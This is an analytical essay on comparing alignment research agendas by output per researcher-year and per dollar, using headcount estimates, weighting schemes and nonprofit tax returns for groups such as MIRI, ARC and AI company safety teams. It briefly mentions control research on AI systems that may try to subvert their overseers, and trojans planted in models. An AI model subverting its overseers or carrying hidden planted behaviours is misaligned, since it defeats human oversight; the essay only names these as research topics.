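# Comparing the output of alignment research agendas by researcher-years and funding

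## What is being compared, and for what purpose

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, which Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), treats as any technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Alignment research groups vary widely in size. A theory nonprofit may have fewer than ten researchers, while the largest AI companies each run several safety teams. Comparing their papers or methods directly mostly shows which group is bigger. The obvious correction is to divide each group's output by the researcher time or money it used.

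The correction matters most in a long-running argument about theory. Some groups have worst-case-motivated agendas, meaning that they look for methods that would work even if the AI system behaved as badly as it could. Critics say that these groups have produced few usable techniques, meaning methods that someone other than the inventors has applied to train, test or monitor an AI system. One commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field on the forum LessWrong, has the impression that "not much has come out of agent foundations", the mathematical study of what agents are and how they could reason reliably. Another commenter, who contributed to that work early on, sees little connection between it and the AI systems now in development, but values it as mathematics and philosophy. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a broader complaint and says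 that many alignment researchers do "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models".

Defenders answer that hardly anyone has tried. In the same LessWrong thread, a commenter replies to a sceptic that only a few people have come close to attempting a physics-like theory of intelligence, and contrasts this with the effort that has gone into deep learning. Nobody in the exchange counts anything, but a count could help, because the critics are judging total output while the defenders have output per researcher in mind. If ten people produce a tenth of what a hundred produce, their total looks poor even though their output per person is the same. A count would not satisfy everyone. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is about as critical of the applied researchers, and describes some of them as working on techniques that will predictably fail for superhuman systems. A long list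 of techniques in use would not impress a reader who shares that view.

### The groups and their agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, it took its present name in 2013, when it turned mainly to technical research and to a highly theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. MIRI (2025) told donors that their money once led to alignment publications and, more recently, to governance work and a book.

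The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit whose theory group tries to express explanations of a neural network's behaviour mathematically. The group wants methods that predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, and that are guaranteed to be at least as accurate as running the network many times and observing the outputs.

In late 2025, Arb Research listed thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, ranging from interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) to trust and safety. Google DeepMind's teams work on interpretability, helping people supervise AI systems, and loss of control, and the company has published a general plan for its safety research. OpenAI has an alignment team alongside larger groups called Safety Systems and Preparedness. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI and noted that much of the company's public safety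 work appears in the long system cards it releases with its models.

An agenda is a line of research with shared aims or methods, and it may span several organisations. A theoretical agenda mainly yields definitions, proofs, arguments and problem statements. For example, MIRI's work on logical uncertainty concerns how a reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it lacks the computing power to check. The work involves no model training and, if it succeeds, produces a definition of good reasoning and a proof that some procedure meets it.

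An empirical agenda mainly produces experiments on trained models, and methods tested on them. One example is inoculation prompting. Researchers worry that a model that picks up a mild bad habit in training will become more inclined to bad behaviour in general, so they instruct the model to show the habit during training, then remove the instruction and check whether the habit persists.

Theory and worst-case thinking go together at MIRI and ARC, but not everywhere. Control, for example, is research on getting useful work out of AI systems that may be actively trying to subvert their overseers. Arb Research classes it as aimed at the worst case but its approach as engineering, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those who do it. A difference in output between MIRI and Anthropic could therefore come from the method, from the assumption about how badly AI systems will behave,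 or from neither.

### The ratio

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. A researcher-year is one FTE of research work for one year. A group with three full-time and two half-time researchers has 4 FTEs, and over eighteen months it does 6 researcher-years of work.

Input is whatever an agenda uses up: researcher-years, but also money, computing power and the work of AI agents. Output is what the agenda produces, counted by a stated rule, such as papers, citations or techniques in use. Normalised output is the one divided by the other:

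normalised output = output ÷ input

With people as the input, this becomes

output per researcher-year = Q ÷ (F × T)

where Q is the number of results that the counting rule admits, F is the average number of FTEs and T is the length of the period in years. If the group above wrote 9 papers in its eighteen months, its normalised output is 9 ÷ (4 × 1.5), or 1.5 papers per researcher-year. Dollars per paper is the same kind of ratio turned upside down, with money as the input.

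The formula is trivial, but deciding which Q and F to use is difficult, and the choice depends on what the answer is for.

### Average, marginal and attributable output

For judging a past record, the natural figure is average output: everything a group produced, divided by everything it used. A funder with a grant to place needs marginal output instead, which is what one more unit of input would add. The two can rank the same groups in opposite orders. The numbers here are invented:

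| | Researcher-years | Results | Average output | Results with one more researcher-year | Marginal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 13 | 1 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 62 | 2 |

Group A could have twice the average output of Group B but half its marginal output. Group A might consist of a founder with a rare insight and three close collaborators, so that a fifth person would spend most of the year learning to think as they do. Group B might have a shared codebase and a queue of experiments that are ready to run but lack staff. A donor who chose Group A for its higher average would get half as many additional results as the same money would have produced at Group B.

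Taking cost into account can reverse the ranking again. Suppose a researcher-year costs $200,000 at Group A and $1 million at Group B, where researchers use a lot of computing power. A grant of $1 million then buys five researcher-years at Group A and one at Group B. If each newcomer at Group A adds one result, the grant yields five results there and two at Group B. That assumption may not hold, because a group of four may not absorb five newcomers as easily as one.

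Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI attempted this kind of judgement, and it shows how easily the purposes mix. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours on the agenda itself. The advisors then met the staff for a day. Their rough verdict was that the five results together amounted to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

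That verdict gives only the numerator of a productivity ratio. The one to three student-years would have to be divided by the researcher-years MIRI spent on the five results. The sample is also poorly suited to estimating an average. MIRI picked works it was proud of, which should push the estimate up. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection tilted towards newer staff, because it wanted to know whether a marginal new hire would make valuable contributions, and because older works might have included collaborations with Paul Christiano, one of its advisors. This was a sensible way to choose papers for a decision about growth, but it makes the student comparison a poor summary of what MIRI had achieved since 2013.

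The larger grant under consideration would have given MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. If all the money had gone to those hires, each extra researcher-year would have cost between $250,000 and $375,000. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, partly for reasons that a count of papers would not measure, such as MIRI's early role in articulating the alignment problem and the value of having some people in the field who think very differently from the rest. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a renewal of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which is not far below the annual amount it had declined to give the year before.

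Testing whether a research philosophy works is harder than either of these tasks. To find out whether it helps to start from the worst case, someone would have to compare what the researchers produced with what the same people would have produced with the same resources under another philosophy. Nobody can observe the latter, so people usually compare groups that hold different philosophies. Comparing MIRI with Anthropic is a weak test because the two also differ in size, funding and access to large models.

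Comparing two agendas within one organization would be a cleaner test. MIRI came close to making this possible in May 2016, when it announced a machine-learning agenda to run alongside Agent Foundations. Both agendas had the same employer and many of the same donors. Open Philanthropy did not review the newer agenda thoroughly because very little work on it existed yet.

### Organisation or agenda

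The unit of comparison can be an organisation or an agenda. An organisation has a payroll, a budget and a legal boundary, so its inputs are comparatively easy to find. It is also what a donor gives money to, which makes it the natural unit for a decision about a grant. But it works badly for questions about a research philosophy. MIRI's staff in 2025 included people working on governance, whose time shouldn't be counted towards agent foundations. A count of MIRI's staff would also miss people such as Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, whose work is listed under agent foundations in Arb Research's survey. At the companies, it is hard to decide which teams to include. Two of Anthropic's thirteen teams, one studying model welfare and the other handling trust and safety, may not count as alignment research, and including them lowers the company's ratio of output to inputs even if its alignment researchers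 are no less productive.

Using the agenda as the unit solves this but creates other problems. Arb Research sorts the field into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans papers and organisations "in a messy many-to-many relation", and suggests that similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" might unite one. Some agendas on the list are tight programmes, such as Anthropic's Circuits work on interpretability. Others are agendas only because the surveyor grouped the work together. "Iterative alignment", the adjustment of models by optimising their outputs, has no leader or manifesto, yet Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense". Membership can be loose even in a small agenda. One of the five outputs listed in the entry for ARC's line of work is a piece by David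 Matolcsi on the obstacles the agenda faces, and the same entry names Matolcsi as the agenda's critic.

The survey also allows people and papers to appear under several agendas. This helps readers find things, but anyone who adds up the entries will count some of them more than once. For example, a sketch by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues of how debate between AI systems could support a safety argument appears under three headings: debate, asymptotic guarantees, and the use of AI to solve alignment. Suppose the sketch took two researcher-years, and we count those years only under debate. The totals for the field would then show three papers for two researcher-years, when there was only one paper.

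Double counting can also inflate inputs. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten names, and each estimates 30 to 60 FTEs. The sum is 60 to 120 FTEs, which could be double the true number if both estimates count the same people. The identical lists may just be a copying error. They are not lists of dedicated staff, since they include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

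To limit double counting, each paper and each researcher-year should have a total weight of one, divided among the agendas it belongs to. Whoever does the counting should set the shares beforehand and divide each paper in the same proportions as the time that went into it. Equal shares are the easiest choice. For instance, Arb Research lists five works under debate. Four of them also appear under the use of AI to solve alignment, and one of those four appears again under asymptotic guarantees. With equal shares, the five works add less than three to debate's total. As a check, the agenda totals should add up to the number of distinct papers and the number of distinct researcher-years.

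One could instead assign each work to a single main agenda. This is quicker, and good enough for comparing two agendas that barely overlap, but the results depend heavily on the judgment of whoever assigns the works.

Comparisons over time need a further precaution, because Arb Research rebuilds its categories every year. *Methodology* calls the taxonomy specific to its year. The 2024 edition divided the field at the top level into "control" and "understanding", while the 2025 edition divides it into "black-box" and "white-box" work, depending on whether researchers look inside the model. The later agendas are also organized more around types of solution and less around charismatic individuals, and the team split and merged many of them. An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, remarked that the big companies seemed to be betting on scalable oversight,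 meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the 2025 edition, a paper with "scalable oversight" in its title sits under both "weak-to-strong generalization" and "supervising AIs improving AIs". A researcher who tracked an agenda by its heading across editions could therefore see its output rise or fall only because the labels had changed. Re-sorting the other years' papers into one year's categories fixes this, though it is tedious.

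Agendas that published nothing also belong in the comparison. Arb Research moves agendas without public output in a given year to the bottom of its list and puts inactive ones in a section called the Graveyard. This is reasonable for a guide to current work. But an agenda that employed three people for a year and published nothing has a normalised output of zero. Computing the field's average from the main entries alone leaves out those three researcher-years and makes the average too high.

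## Counting the researchers

The large AI companies do not publish how many alignment researchers they employ. The F in the ratio, the average number of FTEs, therefore usually comes from outsiders' estimates, most of which cover technical AI safety as a whole. Estimates for the whole field have differed by a factor of three even when one person made them side by side, and estimates for a single company can differ by a factor of more than ten.

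### Estimates of the whole field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists several early estimates, which were round numbers. An article in Vox gave about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 in 2021. In 2022, Benjamin Todd multiplied ten groups by ten researchers each to get 100, and thought the total had been about 30 in 2017. Of two forum posts from 2022, one gave 150 and the other gave 100 to 200.

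McAleese then counted more systematically by listing organisations, estimating the full-time equivalents at each and adding them up. He trusted team pages most, then information from people who worked at the organisation, then a count of the distinct authors of its safety publications, and LinkedIn least. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and included conceptual research as well as machine learning. The total was 277 technical researchers, which he rounded to 300, with a range of 99 to 558.

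The ends of that range match, to within one person, the sums of the rows' low and high ends, so reaching either one would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. They probably aren't fully independent, though, because anyone with a broader definition of safety work would count more people in nearly every row.

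The largest row, labelled "Other", had 80 people. It covered people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, but did not work at any listed organisation. A reader of an earlier version pointed out that four or five of the forum's top authors that year were already counted under their employers. McAleese then went through about six months of authors one by one and arrived at 80. He also cut his count for MIRI from 15 to 10 after comments from readers.

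*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) combines three estimates made for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The first used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and gave a mean of 196 technical FTEs, with a 90% interval of 76 to 536. The second adapted an older estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science, and gave 580 (125 to 1,848). The third was McAleese's count with small changes, and gave 267 (110 to 552).

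Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which is the cube root of their product. For the technical means this is about 312, compared with 348 for an ordinary average, because a geometric mean gives less weight to one very high figure. His published total, which includes governance and advocacy, was about 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. He thought about three quarters of the total was technical.

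Hilton's estimate agrees with McAleese's 300 partly because McAleese's count was one of its three inputs. One of the three counts includes many academics and the other two include few, so their average falls between the definitions and isn't the right number under any of them. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and doubted that more work would help much, because the errors in the underlying data were large.

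*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) found 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations, three years after McAleese's first count. His earlier model had predicted 484 FTEs for that year. He fitted an exponential curve to the historical data and got growth of 21% a year.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the AI companies how many people they have working on safety, and they declined to say. She then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, and published its count in March 2026 (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to the version of the column in Mint, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their combined staff of more than 11,000. Arb Research found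 similar shares at five large companies a few months earlier, with safety teams making up less than 1% of staff at the lowest and less than 5% at the highest.

Glass.ai defined safety broadly, to include aligning models with human values, working on security, and trying to keep chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It included people with the generic title "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. The bug bounty participants do not seem to qualify as full-time staff.

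OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nevertheless told Olson that the figures were too low, but again declined to offer others, so their objections can't be used to correct the count. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people reduce AI risks as their day job. Anthropic's complaint is plausible, since a search of job titles and profiles will miss an engineer who spends half the week on a safety experiment.

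### The 2025 count up close

McAleese's 2025 list is the most useful of these for comparing theory nonprofits with companies, because it puts MIRI, ARC, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in one table. Its total of 604 is less precise than it looks. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn, publications and associated people. He told a reader that the final figure was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

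Estimating headcount from publications is a problem when calculating productivity. If a group publishes little, McAleese may infer that it has few researchers. Dividing its few papers by this small headcount then gives a respectable number of papers per researcher, even if a dozen people spent the year on unsuccessful work. This pulls every group's ratio towards the same value and hides the differences the ratio is meant to measure.

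Readers also found mistakes. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese confirmed the error, and his table now has a single entry of 30. The correction removed 20 FTEs, which is only about 3% of the total but would be several times the whole staff of a small nonprofit.

Other readers thought the companies' figures were too small. One was surprised by how few safety researchers McAleese had found at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. McAleese said he counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that he could be missing many people who sometimes do such work. The figures for academic groups may also be too small. The table lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there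 put the number at about 18.

The past headcounts behind the growth rate are even less reliable, because McAleese assumed that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year since its founding in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

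In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 estimate for the same year was above 100. Another reader suggested that at each update McAleese finds people who had already been working for years. If so, his total for 2025 must also be missing such people, and the reader thought the true number could be 50 to 100% higher, or between 900 and 1,200.

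The revision this argument relies on has another cause. In the 2022 post, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding. Applying that assumption to the 2025 list gives about 34 FTEs for 2016, while the newer assumption gives 108, so the change of assumption can explain the whole rise for that year without any newly discovered people. The older assumption also gives about 25 for 2015, which fits the first reader's memory much better. The 2025 total may well be too low, but the better evidence for this comes from people who know particular teams and find the entries too small.

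Counting young organisations at their present size in past years also overstates the totals for those years, and so understates growth. Going from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 would take growth of about 30% a year. Some of that increase is only better coverage, since the later list has many more organisations, including some that already existed in 2022. But the 2025 list has no "Other" row, which supplied more than a quarter of the 2022 total. It separately lists a couple of individuals and MATS, a training programme whose participants were previously counted in that row, though most independent researchers seem to be missing from the list.

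The absence of independent researchers probably matters most for theory, since a theorist can work alone and without access to large models. In the 2025 list, the active agent foundations groups have 8 FTEs and ARC has 4, together 2% of the field. McAleese also lists 10 technical FTEs at MIRI but says that work closed in 2024, so the total of 604 excludes them. Even if counting independents doubled or tripled the figure for theory, its defenders could reasonably say that hardly anyone is trying it now. The figures are weaker evidence about earlier years, when the field was small and MIRI was a large part of it.

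### What the definition does

McAleese's estimates for the organisations in the recurring comparison are listed below, alongside two broader counts. The figures in brackets are his 95% ranges.

| Organisation | McAleese's 2022 count | McAleese's 2025 count | Broader counts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10 (5–20) | 10, until 2024 | none |
| ARC | 2 (2–5) | 4 | none |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | 119 (Glass.ai) |
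| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | about 200 (testimony) |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | none |

The OpenAI figure of about 200 comes from the trial of Elon Musk's case against the company, where board member Zico Kolter described its safety staff. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), live coverage of the trial, reports that they include a team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a team that writes the specification of how models should behave, and others that carry out investigations. Only one of these teams has alignment as its name and main purpose, so McAleese's 15 and Kolter's 200 could both be roughly right, because they measure different things.

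It is less clear how the 200 fits with Glass.ai's total of 373. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 and OpenAI's 200 leaves 54 people for Google DeepMind and xAI together. That is possible if Google DeepMind's safety staff is barely larger than the 40 or so that McAleese's reader mentioned. More likely, Glass.ai found fewer than 200 people at OpenAI, and OpenAI had some reason to call that figure too low. Olson's column does not give a separate number for OpenAI.

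OpenAI has about four times as many researchers as ARC, a theory nonprofit, if we use McAleese's figures for both, and 50 times as many if we use Kolter's. For any given output, OpenAI's output per person therefore differs by a factor of 13 between the two counts. Replacing McAleese's 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Glass.ai's 373, which also covers xAI, would raise his total for the field from 604 to about 890.

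Arb Research's figure for "iterative alignment" alone is more than 500 people, almost as many as McAleese's figure for the whole field. These teams make models follow instructions, so their work fits a literal reading of the definition of alignment research. But it also makes the product pleasant to use, and many researchers would call it ordinary product development.

No single definition of who counts as a researcher is correct, but the headcount and the output have to use the same one. If all 200 people at OpenAI are counted, the output should include guardrails, evaluations and behaviour specifications; if only 15 are counted, it should exclude everything the other 185 made. The worst mismatch, and an easy one to make, is dividing the number of safety-related papers with OpenAI's name on them by the headcount of the alignment team.

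Headcounts for the small agendas are imprecise. Arb Research gives most theory agendas a range of 1 to 10 FTEs. ARC's agenda has this range and five listed outputs, so it could have produced anywhere from half a paper to five papers per researcher-year. The eight theory agendas with a figure total between 14 and 73 FTEs, not counting agent foundations, which has none. Several names appear under more than one theory agenda, so even the low total may count some people twice. For a group of this size, asking each member how many months they spent on the agenda would be quicker and far more accurate.

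### From headcount to researcher-years

Papers and methods accumulate over years, so we should compare them with total researcher-years, the area under the headcount curve, rather than a single year's headcount. Suppose a group started in 2016 and had 10 FTEs in 2025. If it always had 10, it did 100 researcher-years of work in those ten years. If it started with one and added one a year, it did 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 researcher-years.

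More generally, a group that has N FTEs after Y years has done N × Y researcher-years if its size was constant. If it grew in a straight line from one person, it has done Y × (N + 1) ÷ 2, which is only slightly more than half as much when N is large. Applied to McAleese's 2025 figures, the two assumptions give:

| Organisation | Years counted | FTEs in 2025 | Researcher-years, constant size | Researcher-years, steady growth from one |
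|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2021–2025 | 4 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic | 2021–2025 | 40 | 200 | 102.5 |
| OpenAI | 2016–2025 | 15 | 150 | 80 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010–2025 | 30 | 480 | 248 |

Some of this uncertainty cancels when we compare groups that grew in a similar way. ARC and Anthropic both date from 2021, and Anthropic has 10 times ARC's researcher-years under one assumption and about 8 times under the other. The uncertainty doesn't cancel when one group grew quickly and the other stayed the same size. McAleese puts MIRI at 10 researchers in both of his counts. Using Anthropic's 2025 size for every year since 2021 would roughly double its researcher-years without changing MIRI's, which would make Anthropic look about half as productive as it was.

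Neither assumption suits a team that shrinks. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to a former OpenAI researcher, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. McAleese's two counts for the company, 20 in 2022 and 15 in 2025, are consistent with a decline. Assuming steady growth from one person to 15 would miss the peak, when the team may have done much of its work.

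Interpolating between headcounts from several dates is better than relying on one, provided that the same person made them by the same rule. McAleese gives Anthropic 15 FTEs in 2022 and 40 in 2025. A straight line between the two gives an average of 27.5, or 110 researcher-years over those four calendar years. Using the 2025 figure throughout would give 160. Combining McAleese's 15 with Glass.ai's 119 would be a mistake, because most of the apparent growth would come from the change of definition. Yearly records of salary spending can serve as a further check.

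The same sum gives a rough figure for the whole field. If the number of FTEs grew by 21% a year and reached 604 in 2025, the total since 2010 is

604 × (1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.21² + … + 1/1.21¹⁵) ≈ 3,300 researcher-years

Nearly two thirds of that falls in the five years from 2021 to 2025. Adding up McAleese's table, with each organisation counted at its present size from its first year, gives almost the same total. This is not an independent check, because he fitted the curve to those data, but it shows how much depends on a few old entries. Google DeepMind accounts for 480 of the 3,300 researcher-years, and most of those counted for its early years probably never happened. Assuming growth of 30% a year to the same end point gives a total of about 2,600, three quarters of it in the last five years.

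Most of the work on technical AI safety is recent. A comparison over the whole period therefore sets MIRI, whose technical work goes back much further, against company teams that did most of their work in the last few years. Others have had less time to cite or adopt those teams' work.

### Adjusting for who the researchers are

So far every researcher-year has counted equally, which is clearly a simplification. In his 2022 post, McAleese looked at how many posts each author had written on the Alignment Forum in six months and fitted Lotka's law, in which the number of people who publish X articles is C ÷ Xⁿ. With C = 80 and n = 2.3, about 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and 6 wrote three. He concluded that doubling the number of researchers would double the number of posts. But the formula gives this result only if newcomers have the same mix of prolific and occasional writers as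 existing researchers, which is what one would want to find out.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned a more elaborate adjustment to compare programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines the unit, a quality-adjusted research year (QARY), as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist at peak productivity whose ability is average for the machine learning community. The work must be as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

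Everyone else counts for more or less than this standard scientist. A professor counts as 10 scientists, while an engineer or a PhD student counts as 0.1. Further weights cover ability and the relevance of the research topic. For each person, the model multiplies these together and adds up the result over a career:

QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

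A programme's benefit is the QARYs its participants produce with it minus those they would produce without it. Each weight is in principle an exchange rate. To set the weight for engineers, for example, you ask how many hours of an engineer's work you would give up for one hour of a scientist's.

Multiplying the weights can produce large differences between researchers. In one of the model's baseline cases, a funder pays $500,000 for a talented scientist to spend a year on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The scientist has 10 times average ability and the topic has 10 times the relevance of adversarial robustness, for a combined weight of 100. Small deductions for timing and productivity reduce the year to 84 QARYs. In another baseline case, a PhD student of the same relative ability works on the same topic for five years and produces 8.7 QARYs, or about 1.7 a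 year, so a year of the scientist's work counts for nearly 50 times as much as a year of the student's.

These figures came from surveys of practitioners and from the judgement of the centre's staff. The post describes most assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", with later adjustments for consistency. One reader asked how the differences in ability were estimated, and which inputs were evidence and which were the staff's own views. Another searched the published code for the tenfold ability and found the value set to one everywhere.

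In tests of the model, most results changed by less than a factor of about three when the inputs for costs, job prospects or the gaps between roles were varied. But estimates of a programme's benefit could differ by a factor of a thousand between two views of relevance described as plausible in the post. The centre's totals are therefore of almost no use to anyone who disagrees with it about which research matters, although the structure of the calculation may still be useful.

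To show how role weights alone affect a comparison, the table uses three invented groups that each publish one paper per person per year. The fourth column uses the centre's weights. The last column narrows the gap between scientists and the other roles by a factor of about 3.2, which is one of the changes the post tests.

| Group | People | Papers | Papers per weighted year, original weights | Papers per weighted year, narrower gap |
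|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory nonprofit: 4 scientists | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Company team: 6 scientists, 14 engineers | 20 | 20 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| University group: 1 professor, 5 PhD students | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The three groups have the same output per head. With the original weights, the company team looks almost three times as productive as the theory nonprofit because its 14 engineers count as 1.4 people, and the university group comes last because its professor counts as 10. With the narrower gap between weights, the university group overtakes the theory nonprofit, although no group's work has changed. The 0.1 weight for engineers affects the company team most, and it is least convincing there because engineers in an empirical agenda often build and run the experiments that make the paper possible.

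The other weights are even less suitable for the denominator. The centre designed QARYs to measure a benefit, which ought to be larger when the topic matters more. But if we divide by QARYs, a group working on an important topic has a larger input and so looks less productive. Relevance should instead count towards the value of the output. The discount for time causes a similar problem. In the model, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field. At that rate, one of MIRI's researcher-years in 2015 would weigh as much as nine in 2025, and MIRI would need nine times as many results from it to get the same score.

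Weighting researcher-years by ability is circular if ability is judged by output. The post notes that, once publication records are known, it might be reasonable to rate researchers' abilities several orders of magnitude apart. But if we then divide their publications by those ratings, everyone comes out average. The weights would have to be based on something other than output, such as salary offers or assessments made at the time of hiring, which outsiders can rarely see. For most comparisons, it is safer to leave researcher-years unweighted and report scientists, engineers and students separately, so that readers can apply their own weights to each group.

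## Counting the money at theory nonprofits and in company teams

Funders usually want to know what a result cost, and a count of researchers leaves out spending on support staff, rent and contractors. US nonprofits' finances are better documented than their headcount, because most must file a Form 990, a public annual return that reports income, spending and the highest salaries. Companies do not have to publish what a safety team costs, so outsiders have to estimate it.

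### Reading a Form 990

Five parts of the form are useful here. Part I gives the totals and the number of employees, and Part III describes each programme and its cost. Part VII lists the best-paid staff. Part IX breaks spending down both by kind (wages, rent, travel) and by function (programmes, management, fundraising). Part X is the balance sheet.

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, shows income of $1.53 million, spending of $6.51 million and 28 employees. MIRI spent $4.90 million, about three quarters of the total, on pay, benefits and payroll taxes. By function, it spent $5.01 million on programmes, $1.48 million on management and $0.02 million on fundraising.

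The $5.01 million covers both of MIRI's programmes, research and outreach, so it is too high a figure for research alone. The smaller programme cost $1.76 million. The total also excludes $1.48 million for management, part of which belongs in the cost of research because researchers need someone to run the payroll and keep the office open. The simplest way to divide the management cost is in proportion to what each programme spent.

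It is safer to add executive compensation and other wages together than to compare either line alone across years. The news organisation ProPublica publishes the main figures from these returns. Its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows executive compensation rising from $1.31 million in 2023 to $3.13 million in 2024, while other wages fell from $2.81 million to $1.17 million. The total rose only from about $4.1 million to $4.3 million, so MIRI probably just entered more of its staff on the line for officers and key employees. That line does not measure management pay alone in any case, because it includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is MIRI's chair, head researcher and highest-paid employee.

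### Money received and money spent

The table gives income and spending in millions of dollars. MIRI's figures come from ProPublica. ARC's figures start with its first full year and come from Siviq, a website that reproduces tax data.

| Year | MIRI income | MIRI spending | ARC income | ARC spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | | |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | | |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | | |
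| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | | |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | | |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 4.47 | 1.43 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 10.04 | 6.27 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 5.22 | 9.05 |

A group's spending in a given year funds that year's research, and it can be very different from the group's income. In 2021 MIRI took in almost four times what it spent, so dividing that year's results by income instead of spending would make it look about a quarter as productive. In 2022 dividing by income would make it look nearly three times as productive. From 2021 to 2024, income came to $30.9 million and spending to $25.5 million, so using a longer period removes most of the difference, but not all of it, since MIRI still had $15.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024. That money will pay for later work, if it pays for research at all.

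Income varies from year to year partly because a single grant can pay for several years of work. Under accrual accounting, a nonprofit generally counts an unconditional pledge as income when the donor makes it, even if the payments arrive later. If MIRI booked all $3.75 million of Open Philanthropy's three-year renewal in 2017, that grant made up 63% of the year's income. Timing within the year also matters. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million in November 2022, nearly as much as ARC spent all year, so most of the grant must have paid for later work.

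Adding up the grants that funders announce is a poor substitute for reading ARC's tax returns. Open Philanthropy lists that grant and another of $265,000, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, adds $1.85 million from Founders Pledge and $1.5 million from Effective Ventures. Even if all four grants arrived between 2022 and 2024, they would make up only about a quarter of ARC's $19.7 million income in those years.

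A nonprofit's fundraising posts, such as MIRI's 2025 message to donors, are more useful than its tax return for finding out what the money was for. The return is the better source for amounts, because groups write these posts to raise money and the budgets in them are plans.

### One budget, several activities

ARC's total budget is a bad guide to the cost of its theory work. Until May 2024, ARC also housed a team that tested how well AI systems could act on their own. That team then became a separate nonprofit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). According to Siviq's copy of the 2023 return, ARC spent $6.27 million that year, but only $0.94 million of it on the theory programme. Dividing the total by the number of theory papers would make each paper look almost seven times as expensive as it was.

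The 2024 total is also misleading because it includes grants that nobody had yet used for research. According to Siviq, ARC gave away $4.55 million, nearly all of it to METR as part of the separation, and ARC's return counts this as spending. The table separates these items, in millions of dollars.

| ARC's spending | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | 0 | 4.55 |
| Evaluations programme, without grants | 4.16 | 2.09 |
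| Management and fundraising | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| Theory programme | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| Total | 6.27 | 9.05 |
| Theory programme with its share of management and fundraising | 1.15 | 2.13 |

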